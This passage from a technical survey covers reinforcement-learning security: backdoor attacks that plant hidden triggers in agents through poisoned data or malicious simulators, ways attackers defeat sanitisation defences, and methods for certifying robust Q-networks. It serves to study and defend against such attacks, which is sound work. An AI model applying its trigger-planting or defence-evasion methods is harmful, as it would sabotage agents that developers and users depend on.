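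The guarantee of Maity and Mitra assumes that rewards are corrupted at random, so it does not cover action evasion and action inducing, which target particular actions. These attacks may alter only 2% of all rewards, but they alter every reward for the actions they penalise. If all 20 reward samples for an action are false, the trimmed mean is false too. The Huber loss in Robust IQL has the same limitation.

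The guarantees cover only tables of Q-values, and extending them to deep networks would be difficult. For 99% confidence, Maity and Mitra's trimmed-mean result requires at least 14 reward samples for the same state and action. An Atari agent may never see exactly the same screen that often, so a DQN would need a way to group similar observations before averaging their rewards.

Xu and colleagues suggest protecting the agent's exploration instead. Their attacks succeed because the agent soon stops trying the penalised actions. An agent that treated possible corruption as extra uncertainty would keep returning to those actions, and the attacker would have to use more of the attack budget each time. Researchers have used this idea in algorithms for small, table-based problems, but Xu and colleagues leave a version for deep networks to future work.

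## How poisoned training data plants a hidden trigger

An attacker who tampers with training can plant a *backdoor* in an agent. The agent plays normally until a pattern the attacker chose, the *trigger*, appears in its observation. It then takes an action the attacker also chose in advance, the *target action*. Without the trigger, the agent earns about the same return as it would have without the tampering, so tests that don't include the trigger don't reveal the backdoor.

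Researchers therefore report both the clean return and the *attack success*, how often the agent takes the target action when the trigger is present. The *poisoning rate* is the share of training observations that carry the trigger.

The trigger does not have to be small or hard to see. In Atari experiments it is often a patch in the top left corner of the screen. The patch matters only because the attacker trained the agent to respond to it in a particular way, and an unpoisoned agent usually ignores it.

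### How one network holds both behaviours

In a table of Q-values, an attacker could change the entry for a screen with the patch and keep the original entry for the same screen without it. A DQN can do nearly the same thing with a single hidden unit that outputs 1 when the patch is present and 0 otherwise.

Just as the ball arrives, the Pong agent's Q-values are 0.7 for "up" and −0.9 for "down". Suppose the target action is "down", and the patch-detecting unit feeds into the output for "down" with a weight of 2. With the patch on screen, the unit raises the Q-value of "down" to 1.1, so the agent moves down and misses the ball. Without the patch, the unit adds nothing and the agent moves up as usual.

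Ordinary training does little to remove the backdoor. When the patch detector outputs 0, changing its outgoing weight doesn't affect any Q-value, so the gradient for that weight is zero. The game never displays the patch by itself, so the agent never discovers that "down" is a bad choice when the patch is present. Training can still weaken the backdoor by accident, because it changes other weights that the patch detector depends on.

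During poisoning, the triggered behaviour can affect the ordinary one, because a triggered observation distorts the Bellman target of the ordinary state before it. In the example, the highest Q-value is 1.1 instead of 0.7, which raises that target by 0.99 × 0.4, or about 0.4. But if 0.3% of observations carry the trigger, the average target rises by only about 0.001, so a low poisoning rate protects the clean return.

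### Fixed false rewards

In *TrojDRL*, Kiourti, Wardega and colleagues (2019) planted backdoors in agents playing six Atari games. The agents used an actor-critic method, which learns a policy and a value estimate, instead of a DQN. The attacker added a 3 × 3 patch to some training observations and replaced the reward with 1 if the agent took the target action and −1 otherwise. In a stronger version, the attacker also chose the agent's action on those steps.

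Poisoning 20,000 of 80 million training observations, or 0.025%, was enough to make the agents take the target action 99% to 100% of the time when the patch was present. In Breakout, an agent poisoned without forced actions lost a life after an average of 26 frames with the patch, compared with 723 for an unpoisoned agent shown the same patch. Without the patch, the two agents survived about equally long, at 621 and 613 frames.

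The false rewards give the target action an advantage of 2. This works only if taking that action reduces discounted future reward by less than 2, which is true even at the critical moment in Pong.

Larger fixed rewards do not always help the attacker. *SleeperNets* (Rathbun, Amato and Oprea, 2024) describes one task where the attack fails whatever the size of the reward, and another where it damages normal play. In the second, the agent learns to take a slow route to the finish because the longer journey gives it more chances to collect the false reward.

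### Cancelling the future

SleeperNets avoids both problems by adjusting each false reward to what happens next. The attacker waits until an episode ends, adds the trigger to some of the stored observations and changes their rewards to

false reward = (1 for the target action, 0 for any other) − γ · V(s′)

where V(s′) is the value of the next state. The Bellman equation adds γ · V(s′) back, so the two terms cancel. In every triggered state, the target action is worth exactly 1 and every other action is worth 0, whatever the consequences in the game. The attacker also corrects the reward on the step before, so that the triggered state's value does not leak into ordinary ones.

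Rathbun and colleagues prove that a policy that is optimal under these false rewards takes the target action whenever the trigger appears and is also optimal for the original task. The proof assumes that triggered observations never occur naturally and that the attacker knows the value of each state. In practice, the attacker estimates these values from the rewards in the rest of the episode.

The attack had an average success rate of 100% against PPO agents in each of six environments, including Atari games, driving and stock trading. Without the trigger, the poisoned agents still earned at least 96.5% of an unpoisoned agent's return. In a task where a car merges onto a motorway, with a poisoning rate of 0.5%, TrojDRL without forced actions succeeded only 57% of the time and reduced the agent's return by about 10%.

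### When false rewards must look normal

The corrections in SleeperNets can be very large. On the Atari game Q*bert, where rewards lie between 0 and 1, SleeperNets and TrojDRL produced rewards as high as 6 and as low as −5. A simple range check would catch these values, and many training programs clip rewards anyway.

*Adversarial Inception Backdoor Attacks against Reinforcement Learning* (Rathbun, Oprea and Amato, 2025) shows why reward clipping defeats the earlier designs. Suppose a good action leads to a state that gives a reward of 1 on every later step, while the target action ends the episode with no reward. With γ at 0.99, the good action has a value of 99. SleeperNets would cancel this with a reward of −99, but clipping turns that into 0. The attacker can give the target action a reward of at most 1, so the agent still prefers the good action. Forcing the agent to take the target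 action more often does not help, because it does not change the action's value.

Their attack, Q-Incept, changes the record of what the agent did:

1. The attacker trains a separate DQN on the agent's experience to estimate which actions were good.
2. After an episode, it mostly selects steps where the agent's action was much better or much worse than usual.
3. It adds the trigger to these observations. Where the action was good, it replaces the recorded action with the target action.
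4. It gives the target action the highest reward seen so far and any other action the lowest.

In the example, the agent took the good action and reached the state that gives a reward of 1 per step, but the altered record lists the target action instead. The target action's apparent value is therefore 1 + 99 = 100, which exceeds 99 even though every reward is within the normal range. Q-learning is vulnerable to this tampering because its update can use any stored transition, regardless of which policy chose the action.

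The table compares the three attacks on PPO agents when all must keep rewards within the normal range. Each entry gives attack success, with the clean return in brackets:

| Task | Poisoning rate | Q-Incept | SleeperNets | TrojDRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q*bert | 0.3% | 100% (18,381) | 55.6% (16,840) | 22.5% (17,617) |
| Frogger | 0.3% | 100% (392) | 0% (367) | 4.4% (366) |
| Breakout | 0.1% | 100% (461) | 100% (443) | 99.3% (455) |
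| Highway Merge | 10% | 61.6% (14.85) | 1.5% (15.14) | 1.2% (15.11) |

Breakout was easy for all three, probably because the player can often stand still for several steps without hurting its score. Small action gaps therefore make backdoors easier to plant, as they do with other attacks. On Highway Merge, the attacker's DQN had too little time to learn which actions were good. When Rathbun and colleagues gave the attacker a fully trained DQN, average attack success rose to 93.4%.

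### A simulator that needs no access to rewards

Many developers train agents in simulators written by someone else. The simulator receives actions and returns observations, and the developer's own code computes the rewards. *Beware Untrusted Simulators* (Rathbun, Lin and colleagues, 2026) shows that a malicious simulator can plant a backdoor without seeing or changing any reward.

The Daze attack occasionally adds the trigger to an observation. If the agent responds with the target action, the simulator ignores that action and shows the observation without the trigger, so the agent can choose again. If the agent does anything else, the simulator replaces its actions with random ones for several steps. It also marks the observations during those steps, so the network can learn separate, low values for them.

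The agent's true rewards then train it to take the target action when triggered, because that action loses almost no reward, while any other action leads to a period of random play. Rathbun and colleagues prove that the best policy in this altered simulator always takes the target action when triggered and plays the original task optimally otherwise, provided that random play is never part of an optimal policy.

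That condition can fail in individual states. When the ball is far away in Pong, a few random moves may do no harm, while repeating the choice delays the game by a step and reduces a value of 0.70 to 0.693. The network can still learn the backdoor if random moves are harmful in enough of the other triggered states.

Most of the evidence for Q-Incept and Daze comes from PPO, but both papers include a small test on DQNs, averaged over five runs:

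| Attack | Game | Poisoning rate | Attack success | Clean return | Unpoisoned return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-Incept | Q*bert | 0.5% | 92.6% | 14,092 | 13,724 |
| Q-Incept | Q*bert | 1.0% | 88.5% | 13,574 | 13,724 |
| Daze | Q*bert | 0.3% | 96.5% | 13,529 | 13,574 |
| Daze | Q*bert | 1.0% | 95.0% | 12,805 | 13,574 |
| Daze | Breakout | 0.3% | 74.1% | 334 | 349 |
| Daze | Breakout | 1.0% | 90.1% | 321 | 349 |

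These results show that attackers can plant backdoors in DQNs that take images as input, with little apparent loss of clean return. Small differences in return are weak evidence, because scores on Q*bert varied by roughly 1,000 points or more between runs. The unpoisoned Q*bert result in the Daze paper has exactly the same average and spread as the 1% poisoned result in the Q-Incept paper, which may be a copying error.

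For the DQN test, Q-Incept altered transitions as the training program drew them from the replay buffer. If it had altered them when they entered the buffer, the alterations could have become less effective as the network changed. PPO avoids this problem because it uses each episode once and then discards it.

The same attack can succeed at different rates against different learning methods. At a poisoning rate of 0.3% on Breakout, Daze succeeded 97.6% of the time with PPO but only 74.1% with DQN. On simulated robots, it worked better against TD3 than against PPO. Rathbun and colleagues suggest this is because TD3's training targets include the learned values of next states, so the low value of random play directly lowers the value of disobeying. DQN's targets also include these values, yet Daze did worse against DQN than against PPO on both Atari games, so this cannot be the whole explanation.

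### Triggers in stored datasets

An agent that learns from a fixed dataset cannot try the target action and see its real result. But methods for learning from datasets usually discourage actions that rarely appear in the data, which makes crude poisoning less effective. According to *Safety in Embodied AI* (2026), an earlier attack called BAFFLE inserts high-reward trajectories generated by weak agents.

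*CS-GBA* (Zhao, Ding and colleagues, 2026) chooses the transitions to poison more carefully. The attacker trains their own Q-network on the clean data and picks the 5% of transitions with the largest gap between the Q-value and its Bellman target, since these influence learning the most. The trigger sets one sensor reading to a high but valid value that does not fit the other readings. The attacker then replaces the recorded action with a similar but worse one and attaches a high reward.

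The attack targeted CQL, IQL and BCQ, which learn Q-values but in these tests controlled simulated robots with continuous actions. On the Walker2d robot, a CQL agent's clean return of 3,430 fell to 452 when the trigger appeared every 10 steps. BAFFLE, which poisoned 10% of the data, reduced the return from 3,402 to 1,336. When Zhao and colleagues instead poisoned a random 5% of transitions, the return with the trigger was still 2,972, so the false reading alone is unlikely to explain the drop to 452.

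The effect depended heavily on how often the trigger appeared. When it appeared once every 20 steps, the Walker2d agent still earned a return of 3,166. These figures measure lost return rather than how often the agent took the target action, so they cannot be compared with the success rates for Q-Incept and Daze.

### Printed triggers on a real robot

An attacker may control what a physical robot's camera sees but not what its other sensors detect. Huang, Ye and colleagues (2026) tested such an attack in *When Backdoors Meet Partial Observability*, using a small wheeled robot that steers with a camera and a laser distance sensor. Their attack, DGBA, uses a printed patch on the floor as the trigger and trains the agent on many versions of the patch, produced by an image generator and varied in size, brightness and contrast.

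With a poisoning rate of 5%, the patch worked in 83.5% of trials on a PPO agent. Without the patch, the poisoned agent reached its goal 89.1% of the time, compared with 91.1% for an unpoisoned agent. On a TRPO agent, the patch worked in 76.3% of trials. Without the patch, that agent reached its goal 90.7% of the time, compared with 93.4% for an unpoisoned agent. Using a single fixed patch reduced the attack's success rate on PPO to 43.4%. The experiments did not include Q-learning.

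In this study, the attacker poisons the data, and the training procedure also updates the policy directly towards the target behaviour. This makes the comparison with SleeperNets, which succeeded in only 21.3% of trials, somewhat unfair. The Daze study also ran poisoned agents on two real robots, which took the target action when the trigger appeared, but it measured success rates only in simulation.

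The six attacks need very different kinds of access:

| Attack | What the attacker changes | False rewards | Proven guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| TrojDRL | Observations, rewards and sometimes actions | Fixed at 1 or −1 | None, and it fails on some tasks |
| SleeperNets | Stored observations and rewards | Any size | Yes |
| Q-Incept | Stored observations, actions and rewards | Within the normal range | Yes |
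| Daze | Observations and the simulator's response to actions | None | Yes, if random play is never optimal |
| CS-GBA | Observations, actions and rewards in a fixed dataset | Within the range of the data | None |
| DGBA | Camera images and the policy's updates | None | None |

The guarantees apply to the best policy in the tampered environment. A DQN may not find that policy, which is one reason attack success in the DQN tests stayed below 100%.

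### Finding and removing a backdoor

Kiourti and colleagues tested their actor-critic agents with two detection methods designed for image classifiers. *Activation clustering* groups training examples by the network's internal activity and looks for a separate group of poisoned ones. It failed, partly because so few examples were poisoned and partly because a normal agent may choose the same action for different reasons. *Neural Cleanse* searches for a small pattern that makes the network give one particular output. It recovered something close to the patch when the backdoor had a single target action, but failed when the trigger made the agent act at random.

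Another approach, *state sanitisation*, cleans each observation before the agent sees it. The defender collects clean observations and finds the combinations of pixels that account for most of their variation, then keeps only the part of each new observation that these combinations can reproduce. This removes a trigger completely if it has nothing in common with normal images, but leaves a trace if it overlaps with them.

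In the Q-Incept study, Rathbun and colleagues exploited that trace. Against an ordinary trigger on Q*bert, sanitisation reduced attack success to 18% while keeping the return high. They then ran the same sanitisation themselves and trained the agent to respond to the trace. At test time the attacker shows the original patch, and the defence turns it into the pattern the agent recognises. Against this attack, no setting of the defence gave both low attack success and a high return. Rathbun and colleagues extend this criticism to BIRD, another defence that aims to work against any attack, but they did not test BIRD.

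*ORAN-DEFEND* (2026) uses a similar method to protect agents that control mobile phone networks. It reports complete recovery with as few as eight clean observations. But it assumes that the trigger lies entirely outside the range of normal observations, and the adapted Q-Incept trigger is designed to violate that assumption.

Triggers that look like part of the game are also hard to remove. In *Mitigating Deep Reinforcement Learning Backdoors in the Neural Activation Space*, Vyas, Hicks and Mavroudis (2024) found that sanitisation methods worked poorly against such triggers in Breakout. The network's internal activity still differed when the trigger was present, so they propose a detector trained on activity from clean play. This is compatible with the failure of activation clustering, because clustering has to find a few poisoned examples in a mixed training set, whereas the detector starts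 from examples known to be clean.

Clean examples may not be available if the simulator is malicious, as in Daze, because observations collected from it may already contain the trigger. Rathbun and colleagues recommend simulators whose code the developer can inspect, though they accept that inspection can miss problems. Checking the training data would also not catch every backdoor. *Plan2Cleanse* (2026) describes an attack that plants one by editing a trained network's weights, without using any data.

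A trigger may also be a sequence of events instead of a pattern in one image, a distinction made in *BehaviorGuard* (2026). A defence that checks each observation separately could miss such a sequence. In competitive games, the trigger can be a series of moves by the opponent. *PolicyCleanse* (2022) uses reinforcement learning to search for moves that set off the backdoor, and then tries to remove it. *PolicyCleanse* acknowledges that an attacker who adapts to the search can weaken the defence, but argues that doing so also makes the backdoor less effective and easier to notice.

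Kiourti and colleagues tested detection on actor-critic agents, and the sanitisation test on Q*bert used PPO. These tests don't show how well the same defences would find or remove a backdoor in a DQN.

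## Training and checking Q-networks for resistance to perturbation

The earliest defence against test-time attacks was to include them in training. The training program alters some of the frames the agent sees, stores the altered frames in the replay buffer and otherwise trains as usual. In Behzadan and Munir's 2017 experiments, DQNs that recovered from attacks at moderate rates during training withstood later attacks better than DQNs trained without them.

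The benefit did not survive a stronger attack. Zhang and colleagues trained DQNs with half the frames under attack, then tested them with ten-step PGD at a radius of 1/255:

| Game | Clean return | Return under PGD |
|---|---|---|
| Pong | 10.1 | −21.0 |
| Freeway | 25.4 | 0.0 |
| BankHeist | 1,126 | 9.4 |
| RoadRunner | 22,944 | 14 |

Without an attacker, vanilla DQNs in the same study scored 21 in Pong and 34 in Freeway, so this training lowered attack-free scores. It also gave almost no protection against attacks.

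One likely reason is that an altered frame in the buffer trains only the Q-value of the action the agent took. Minimizing the squared error does not ensure that this value stays above those of the other actions. The frame also contains only one of the possible perturbations within the radius, and it becomes outdated as the weights change.

Later methods add a penalty to the training loss. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning through Bootstrapped Opportunistic Curriculum* (2022) describes two common ways to compute the penalty. The training program can penalise either the damage done by an attack it runs or a calculated upper limit on the damage any attack could do.

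### What each method penalises

Zhang and colleagues' method, SA-DQN, penalises perturbations that bring another action close to the greedy one. Let a be the greedy action for the true observation x. The penalty is

max( largest value of Q(x′, b) − Q(x′, a), −c )

where x′ is any observation within the radius, b is any other action and c is a small positive constant. Suppose c is 0.1. If the worst perturbation puts b ahead by 0.2, the penalty is 0.2. Training can reduce it until a leads every rival by at least 0.1 throughout the radius, after which the penalty stays at −0.1.

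SA-DQN treats all changes of action alike. In a game like Pong, it trains the network to keep valuing "up" above "down" even when the ball is far away and the choice hardly matters. It also trains the network to keep choosing its current highest-valued action when the input is perturbed, even if that action is a mistake.

Oikarinen, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning through Adversarial Loss*, weight the penalty by how much worse the other action is. Their method, RADIAL-DQN, calculates a range for each Q-value that covers every perturbation within the radius. If a is the action taken and G is its lead over b on the true observation, the penalty for b is

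G · max( 0, highest Q(b) − lowest Q(a) + G/2 )

If b has the higher Q-value, G counts as zero. The term G/2 demands a margin between the two ranges.

Suppose an attacker can move each Q-value in Pong by up to 0.5. While the ball is far away, the Q-values are 0.70 and 0.686, a gap G of 0.014. Their possible ranges overlap almost completely, but the penalty is only about 0.014 because it is scaled by G. As the ball arrives, the Q-values are 0.7 and −0.9, so G is 1.6. The ranges are now 0.6 apart, which is 0.2 short of the required margin of 0.8, so the penalty is 1.6 × 0.2 = 0.32. Training therefore puts more weight on states where the choice of action matters more.

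Both penalties consider one decision at a time. *Efficient Adversarial Training without Attacking* (Liang, Sun and colleagues, 2022) illustrates the problem with two routes home, one of which passes close to a bomb. Both routes are safe without an attacker, but a single small error on the route near the bomb is fatal. An agent can keep its actions fairly stable and still choose that route.

Their method, WocaR-DQN, trains a second network to estimate the return under the worst attack. Its target is

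r + γ · min W(s′, b)

where W is the second network's estimate and the minimum covers only the actions an attacker could cause in s′. Suppose W gives 0.7 for "up" and −0.9 for "down", and there is no immediate reward. If the attacker cannot make the agent choose "down", the target is 0.99 × 0.7, or about 0.69. If the attacker can, it drops to about −0.89. The main network learns to prefer actions with a high ordinary value and a high worst-case value. WocaR-DQN also penalises unstable actions more heavily in states where the choice matters most. It needs no extra play to train an attacker.

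A fourth method, CAR-DQN from Li and colleagues, trains on the largest Bellman error over observations within the perturbation radius instead of the error on the true observation.

### Calculating what an attacker could do

*Interval bound propagation* replaces each input with the range of values an attacker could give it, then calculates the range of every result that follows. For a weighted sum, the range extends above and below the ordinary result by the radius of the input range times the sum of the absolute weights. Most networks then apply a ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero, so the method applies it to both ends of the range.

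Take a layer with two inputs, x₁ = 0.6 and x₂ = 0.4, and let its two outputs be the Q-values:

- up = max(0, 2x₁ − x₂)
- down = max(0, x₁ − x₂)

The ordinary values are 0.8 and 0.2. With a radius of 0.1, "up" can move by at most 0.1 × (2 + 1) = 0.3, and "down" by at most 0.1 × (1 + 1) = 0.2:

| Radius | Range for "up" | Range for "down" | Proof that "up" stays ahead? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.5 to 1.1 | 0 to 0.4 | Yes |
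| 0.2 | 0.2 to 1.4 | 0 to 0.6 | No |

At a radius of 0.2 the ranges overlap, yet no attack can succeed, because "up" always exceeds "down" by at least 0.2. The value of "up" is lowest at x₁ = 0.4 and x₂ = 0.6, where "down" is zero. The value of "down" is highest at x₁ = 0.8 and x₂ = 0.2, where "up" is 1.4. The ranges overlap because the method compares the lowest "up" with the highest "down", although the two cannot occur together.

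Each layer of a deep network starts from the previous layer's ranges, so this looseness builds up. This method is one of a family called *convex relaxations*. Others in the family can give tighter ranges but usually take more computation. Training on the bounds also helps, because wide ranges raise the penalty and the network learns weights that keep them narrow.

The *action certification rate* is the share of frames in the test episodes for which the bounds prove that no perturbation within the radius can change the greedy action. If the rate is 100%, no attack within the radius can change any action in those episodes, so the return under attack equals the clean return. At 90%, a Pong episode of 1,250 frames has 125 frames without a proof, and a changed action in one of them can lead the agent into states that the test never visited.

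For this reason, a high rate does not guarantee the return. Zhang and colleagues could guarantee the return in Pong, but consider this impossible for most tasks because the environments are too complex. Oikarinen and colleagues avoid the term "certified defence" because training alone proves nothing about observations the agent has not yet seen, each of which needs its own calculation.

### The four-game comparison

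Li and colleagues compared the four methods at a radius of 1/255. They started from the same vanilla network, already trained for 6 million steps, and trained it for another 4.5 million with each defence while gradually raising the radius from zero. All four kept a perfect score of 21 in Pong under PGD and MinBest, so BankHeist separates them better. The lowest return is the worse of the results under the two attacks:

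| Method | Certified in Pong | BankHeist, clean return | BankHeist, lowest return | Certified in BankHeist | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vanilla DQN | 0% | 1,317 | 0 | 0% | – |
| SA-DQN | 100% | 1,236 | 1,232 | 99.1% | 27 hours |
| RADIAL-DQN | 89.8% | 1,342 | 1,342 | 98.2% | 12 hours |
| WocaR-DQN | 97.9% | 1,315 | 1,312 | 98.7% | 20 hours |
| CAR-DQN | 98.6% | 1,350 | 1,347 | 97.4% | 14 hours |

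All four defences work well at this radius. Their ranking is much less certain, because each return is an average over 50 episodes and does not show how much results would vary between training runs. Certification rates can also vary a lot. SA-DQN's rate on RoadRunner was 81.9% in this comparison but only 47.5% in Zhang and colleagues' paper.

Li and colleagues also trained SA-DQN and CAR-DQN in two ways, using either PGD or convex relaxation to estimate the worst perturbation. The CAR-DQN results with bounds in this table come from a separate experiment in the same paper:

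| Game | Method | Trained with | Clean return | Lowest return | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway | Vanilla DQN | – | 33.9 | 0.0 | 0% |
| Freeway | SA-DQN | PGD | 33.6 | 21.1 | 25.0% |
| Freeway | SA-DQN | Bounds | 30.0 | 30.0 | 100% |
| Freeway | CAR-DQN | PGD | 34.0 | 33.7 | 0% |
| Freeway | CAR-DQN | Bounds | 33.3 | 33.2 | 98.1% |
| RoadRunner | Vanilla DQN | – | 41,492 | 0 | 0% |
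| RoadRunner | SA-DQN | PGD | 33,380 | 20,482 | 0% |
| RoadRunner | SA-DQN | Bounds | 46,372 | 44,960 | 81.9% |
| RoadRunner | CAR-DQN | PGD | 49,700 | 43,286 | 0% |
| RoadRunner | CAR-DQN | Bounds | 49,500 | 48,050 | 94.7% |

The PGD-trained CAR-DQN kept almost all of its score in Freeway, although the bounds could not certify any frames. Both results are possible because the damage PGD does is a lower limit on the worst-case damage, while interval bounds give an upper limit. Suppose an action leads by 0.5, PGD reduces the lead to 0.3, and the bounds allow it to fall to −0.4. The true worst-case lead is between −0.4 and 0.3, and only a stronger attack or a tighter bound could narrow that range.

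Training with PGD does nothing to keep the calculated ranges narrow, so they can be too wide to prove anything even if the network is hard to attack. A rate of 0% therefore means the proof failed, not that an attack exists.

A certification rate of 100% can also be misleading, because an agent that always took the same action would reach it however badly it played. SA-DQN reached 100% in Freeway, but its clean return was 30.0, about four points below vanilla DQN's.

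These certificates cover changes of up to one shade per pixel. They do not cover the rotations and brightness changes that Korkmaz tested.

### Limiting sensitivity through the network's design

A network can also have a built-in limit on how fast its outputs change, called a *Lipschitz bound*. If the bound is K, changing the input by a Euclidean distance d changes the output by at most Kd. This holds for every input, including those the agent has never seen.

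A DQN's action can be certified only if its Q-value leads the next highest by more than √2 · K times the length of the perturbation, where K is the network's Lipschitz constant. Changing every pixel of one 84 by 84 frame by one shade gives a perturbation of length 84/255, or about 0.33. If K is 10, the lead would have to exceed 4.7, but at the critical moment in Pong it is only 1.6. Lowering K helps only if the gaps between Q-values shrink proportionally less than K does.

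Barbara, Wang and Manchester (2024), in *On Robust Reinforcement Learning with Lipschitz-Bounded Policy Networks*, tested these networks on Pong and on swinging up a pendulum. They trained the agents with PPO, not Q-learning, so the results are indirect evidence about DQNs. A smaller Lipschitz bound generally made the agent harder to disrupt with noise or PGD attacks. In Pong, successful attacks on a bounded agent made the opponent's paddle appear in a different place and partly hid the ball.

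The method of enforcing the bound mattered greatly. Finding a network's exact Lipschitz constant is computationally intractable in general, so a common method limits each layer separately and multiplies the limits. This overestimates the network's sensitivity, because the direction one layer stretches most may not be the one the next layer stretches most. *Spectral normalisation*, which works this way, never produced a winning Pong agent when the bound was 20 or less. The Sandwich layer, a newer design, gives a tighter estimate and kept performance on unperturbed inputs high.

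Setting the bound too low still hurt performance. Sandwich networks played Pong worse with K at 5, though Barbara and colleagues suspect that these networks needed more training. The pendulum task gives a clearer reason not to set the bound too low. Its best policy switches abruptly between pushing one way and the other, and a very smooth network cannot do that.

### Rounding the input

Another defence rounds the network's inputs rather than modifying the network. Luu, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Adversarial Perturbations for Deep Reinforcement Learning via Vector Quantization*, learn a small set of permitted values for each input and replace every reading with the nearest one. The agent trains on the rounded inputs.

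Suppose a defense rounds each reading to the nearer of two permitted values, 0.2 and 0.6, and an attacker can change a reading by at most 0.05. A reading of 0.30 still rounds to 0.2, so the attack has no effect. But the attacker can push a reading of 0.39 over the boundary at 0.4, so that it rounds to 0.6 instead of 0.2. Rounding then turns a change of at most 0.05 into one of 0.4. The defense therefore guarantees an unchanged action only when no reading is within 0.05 of the boundary.

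Permitting fewer values leaves fewer boundaries between them but discards more information. In Luu and colleagues' test on recorded data from a walking robot, using fewer values protected better against PGD but slightly reduced accuracy on clean data.

Rounding an agent's inputs can do more harm than the attack if the agent was not trained with rounding. Mohan and colleagues rounded the inputs of an already trained LunarLander DQN to 16 levels. Averaged over five perturbation radii, its return under PGD was 43% of the clean return, compared with 85% without rounding. Averaging the last three observations instead gave 87%, slightly better than no defence. Mohan and colleagues suggest that rounding may suit images better than a few physical readings.

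### Certificates from random noise

*Randomised smoothing* averages the Q-values for many copies of an observation, each with different random noise added. A small perturbation has a limited effect on this average because the noisy copies of the original and perturbed observations largely overlap.

Li, Panda and Xiang (2026), in *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations*, review several certificates of this kind. One framework, CROP, certifies individual actions. If the noise has standard deviation σ, the action cannot change as long as the Euclidean length of the perturbation is less than

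(σ/2) · [ Φ⁻¹(q₁) − Φ⁻¹(q₂) ]

Here q₁ and q₂ are the two highest averaged Q-values, rescaled so that the lowest possible value is 0 and the highest is 1. Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into the matching point on a standard normal curve.

Suppose Q-values lie between −1 and 1 and the noise has a standard deviation σ of 0.1. The certified length is about 0.13 for a critical decision with averaged Q-values of 0.7 and −0.9, but only about 0.0015 for one with 0.70 and 0.686. Changing every pixel of a frame by one shade is a perturbation of length 0.33. To certify even the critical decision against that change, σ would have to be about 0.25, a quarter of the range from black to white. A network could rarely keep such a large gap between its averaged Q-values under that much noise unless it had trained for it.

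Other certificates give a lower limit on the expected return of an agent that acts on noisy observations. They cover the whole episode, which avoids the main weakness of action certificates. But the guarantee applies to the noisy agent, not the original one, and it assumes the attacker has a fixed total budget for the episode. Changing every pixel by one shade for 1,000 frames would take a budget of 0.33 × √1,000, or about 10.4, measured as Euclidean length, so a certificate for a budget of 1 covers a much weaker attacker.

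In September 2026, Li, Panda and Xiang extended these certificates to agents that avoid risk. They score a policy by roughly its average return plus β/2 times the variance, where β is negative. If β is −1, a policy with average 10 and variance 4 scores about 8, while one with average 9 and variance 1 scores about 8.5. The exact score never exceeds the average return, so a lower bound on the score is also a lower bound on the average.

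In the experiments, training agents to avoid risk generally raised the certified limit, especially for larger budgets. Too much caution lowered it again, because the agents gave up too much reward. The experiments used standard control tasks and a machine-replacement problem, so they do not show how large a return could be certified for an Atari DQN.

### Detecting altered observations

A detector leaves the agent unchanged and looks for signs of tampering. Korkmaz and Brown-Cohen (2023), in *Detecting Adversarial Directions in Deep Reinforcement Learning to Make Robust Decisions*, measure how the softmax loss curves around each observation by taking a small step along the sign of the gradient and comparing the actual change in the loss with the change the gradient predicts. At ordinary observations, the resulting loss is usually well below the predicted value. The difference tends to be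 smaller at manipulated observations because the attacker has already searched nearby for one that suits the attack.

The detector learns the normal range from clean episodes and flags anything too far outside it. It needs one gradient computation and two runs of the network per observation. On seven Atari games, with a false-alarm rate of 1% on clean frames, it caught at least 99.4% of FGSM perturbations and between 71.3% and 98.8% of Carlini–Wagner ones.

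Korkmaz and Brown-Cohen then designed a Carlini–Wagner attack that was also meant to keep the detector's measurement normal. Detection rates fell, ranging from 38.1% in Seaquest to 84.9% in RoadRunner. They considered only versions of the attack that kept at least 90% of its effect, so an attacker willing to do less damage might escape detection more often.

A detector this weak may still expose a long attack. If it had an independent 38.1% chance of catching each altered frame, an attacker would have less than a 1% chance of altering ten frames unnoticed. But a single well-timed perturbation would go undetected about 62% of the time, and one may be enough to make the agent lose a point.

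Detection also does not identify a safe action to take instead. At 15 decisions a second, a 1% false-alarm rate produces a false alarm about every seven seconds. Responding to an alarm can do harm, as it did in Mohan and colleagues' LunarLander tests.

### Whether robustness costs clean return

If small perturbations never change the best action, as Li and colleagues assume, making an agent robust need not reduce its return on unperturbed inputs. *Towards Optimal Adversarial Robust Reinforcement Learning with Infinity Measurement Error* (2025) extends the argument to agents that learn a policy directly.

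In Atari tests without an attacker, CAR-DQN and RADIAL-DQN scored at least as well as vanilla DQN on BankHeist. SA-DQN scored about 6% lower than vanilla DQN on BankHeist and 12% lower on Freeway, so how much robust training lowers these scores depends on the method.

In December 2025, several of the same researchers reported a much larger cost in *On the Tension Between Optimality and Adversarial Robustness in Policy Optimization*. Li, Lv and colleagues trained simulated robots either normally or against the strongest attacker they could find. The worst return is the lowest under six attacks:

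| Robot | Clean return, normal training | Clean return, robust training | Worst return, normal training | Worst return, robust training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,081 | 2,101 | 79 | 1,001 |
| Walker2d | 4,662 | 2,095 | 336 | 1,270 |
| HalfCheetah | 5,048 | 1,412 | −213 | 1,079 |
| Ant | 5,381 | 1,709 | −3,107 | 1,648 |

Robust training reduced the clean return by 32% to 72%. This is consistent with the theory, which describes the best possible policy. Training improves a policy in small steps, so it can stop at a worse policy that no small step improves. Li, Lv and colleagues argue that a very strong attacker creates many more such policies. For example, a robot that has half learned to run may fall whenever the attacker interferes, so training favours walking slowly, even if a fully learned run would be fast and stable.

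BARPO, the proposed remedy, adjusts the attacker's strength during training. It consistently did better than training against the strongest attacker, which supports the study's explanation. The study did not include DQNs, and the four-game results show that a DQN can avoid most of this loss in performance at a radius of 1/255. It is less clear whether a DQN could do so at larger radii or on harder tasks.

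### Testing a defended agent

In one configuration of CAR-PPO, the method from the 2025 extension, an agent's return was 3,649 without an attack and 3,947 under an attack guided by value estimates, but an attacker trained by reinforcement learning cut it to 650. A credible test therefore needs attackers that are trained against the defended agent and designed with knowledge of the defence. PGD and MinBest, the two attacks in the four-game comparison, target only the current decision, so the certification rates are stronger evidence of robustness than the returns.

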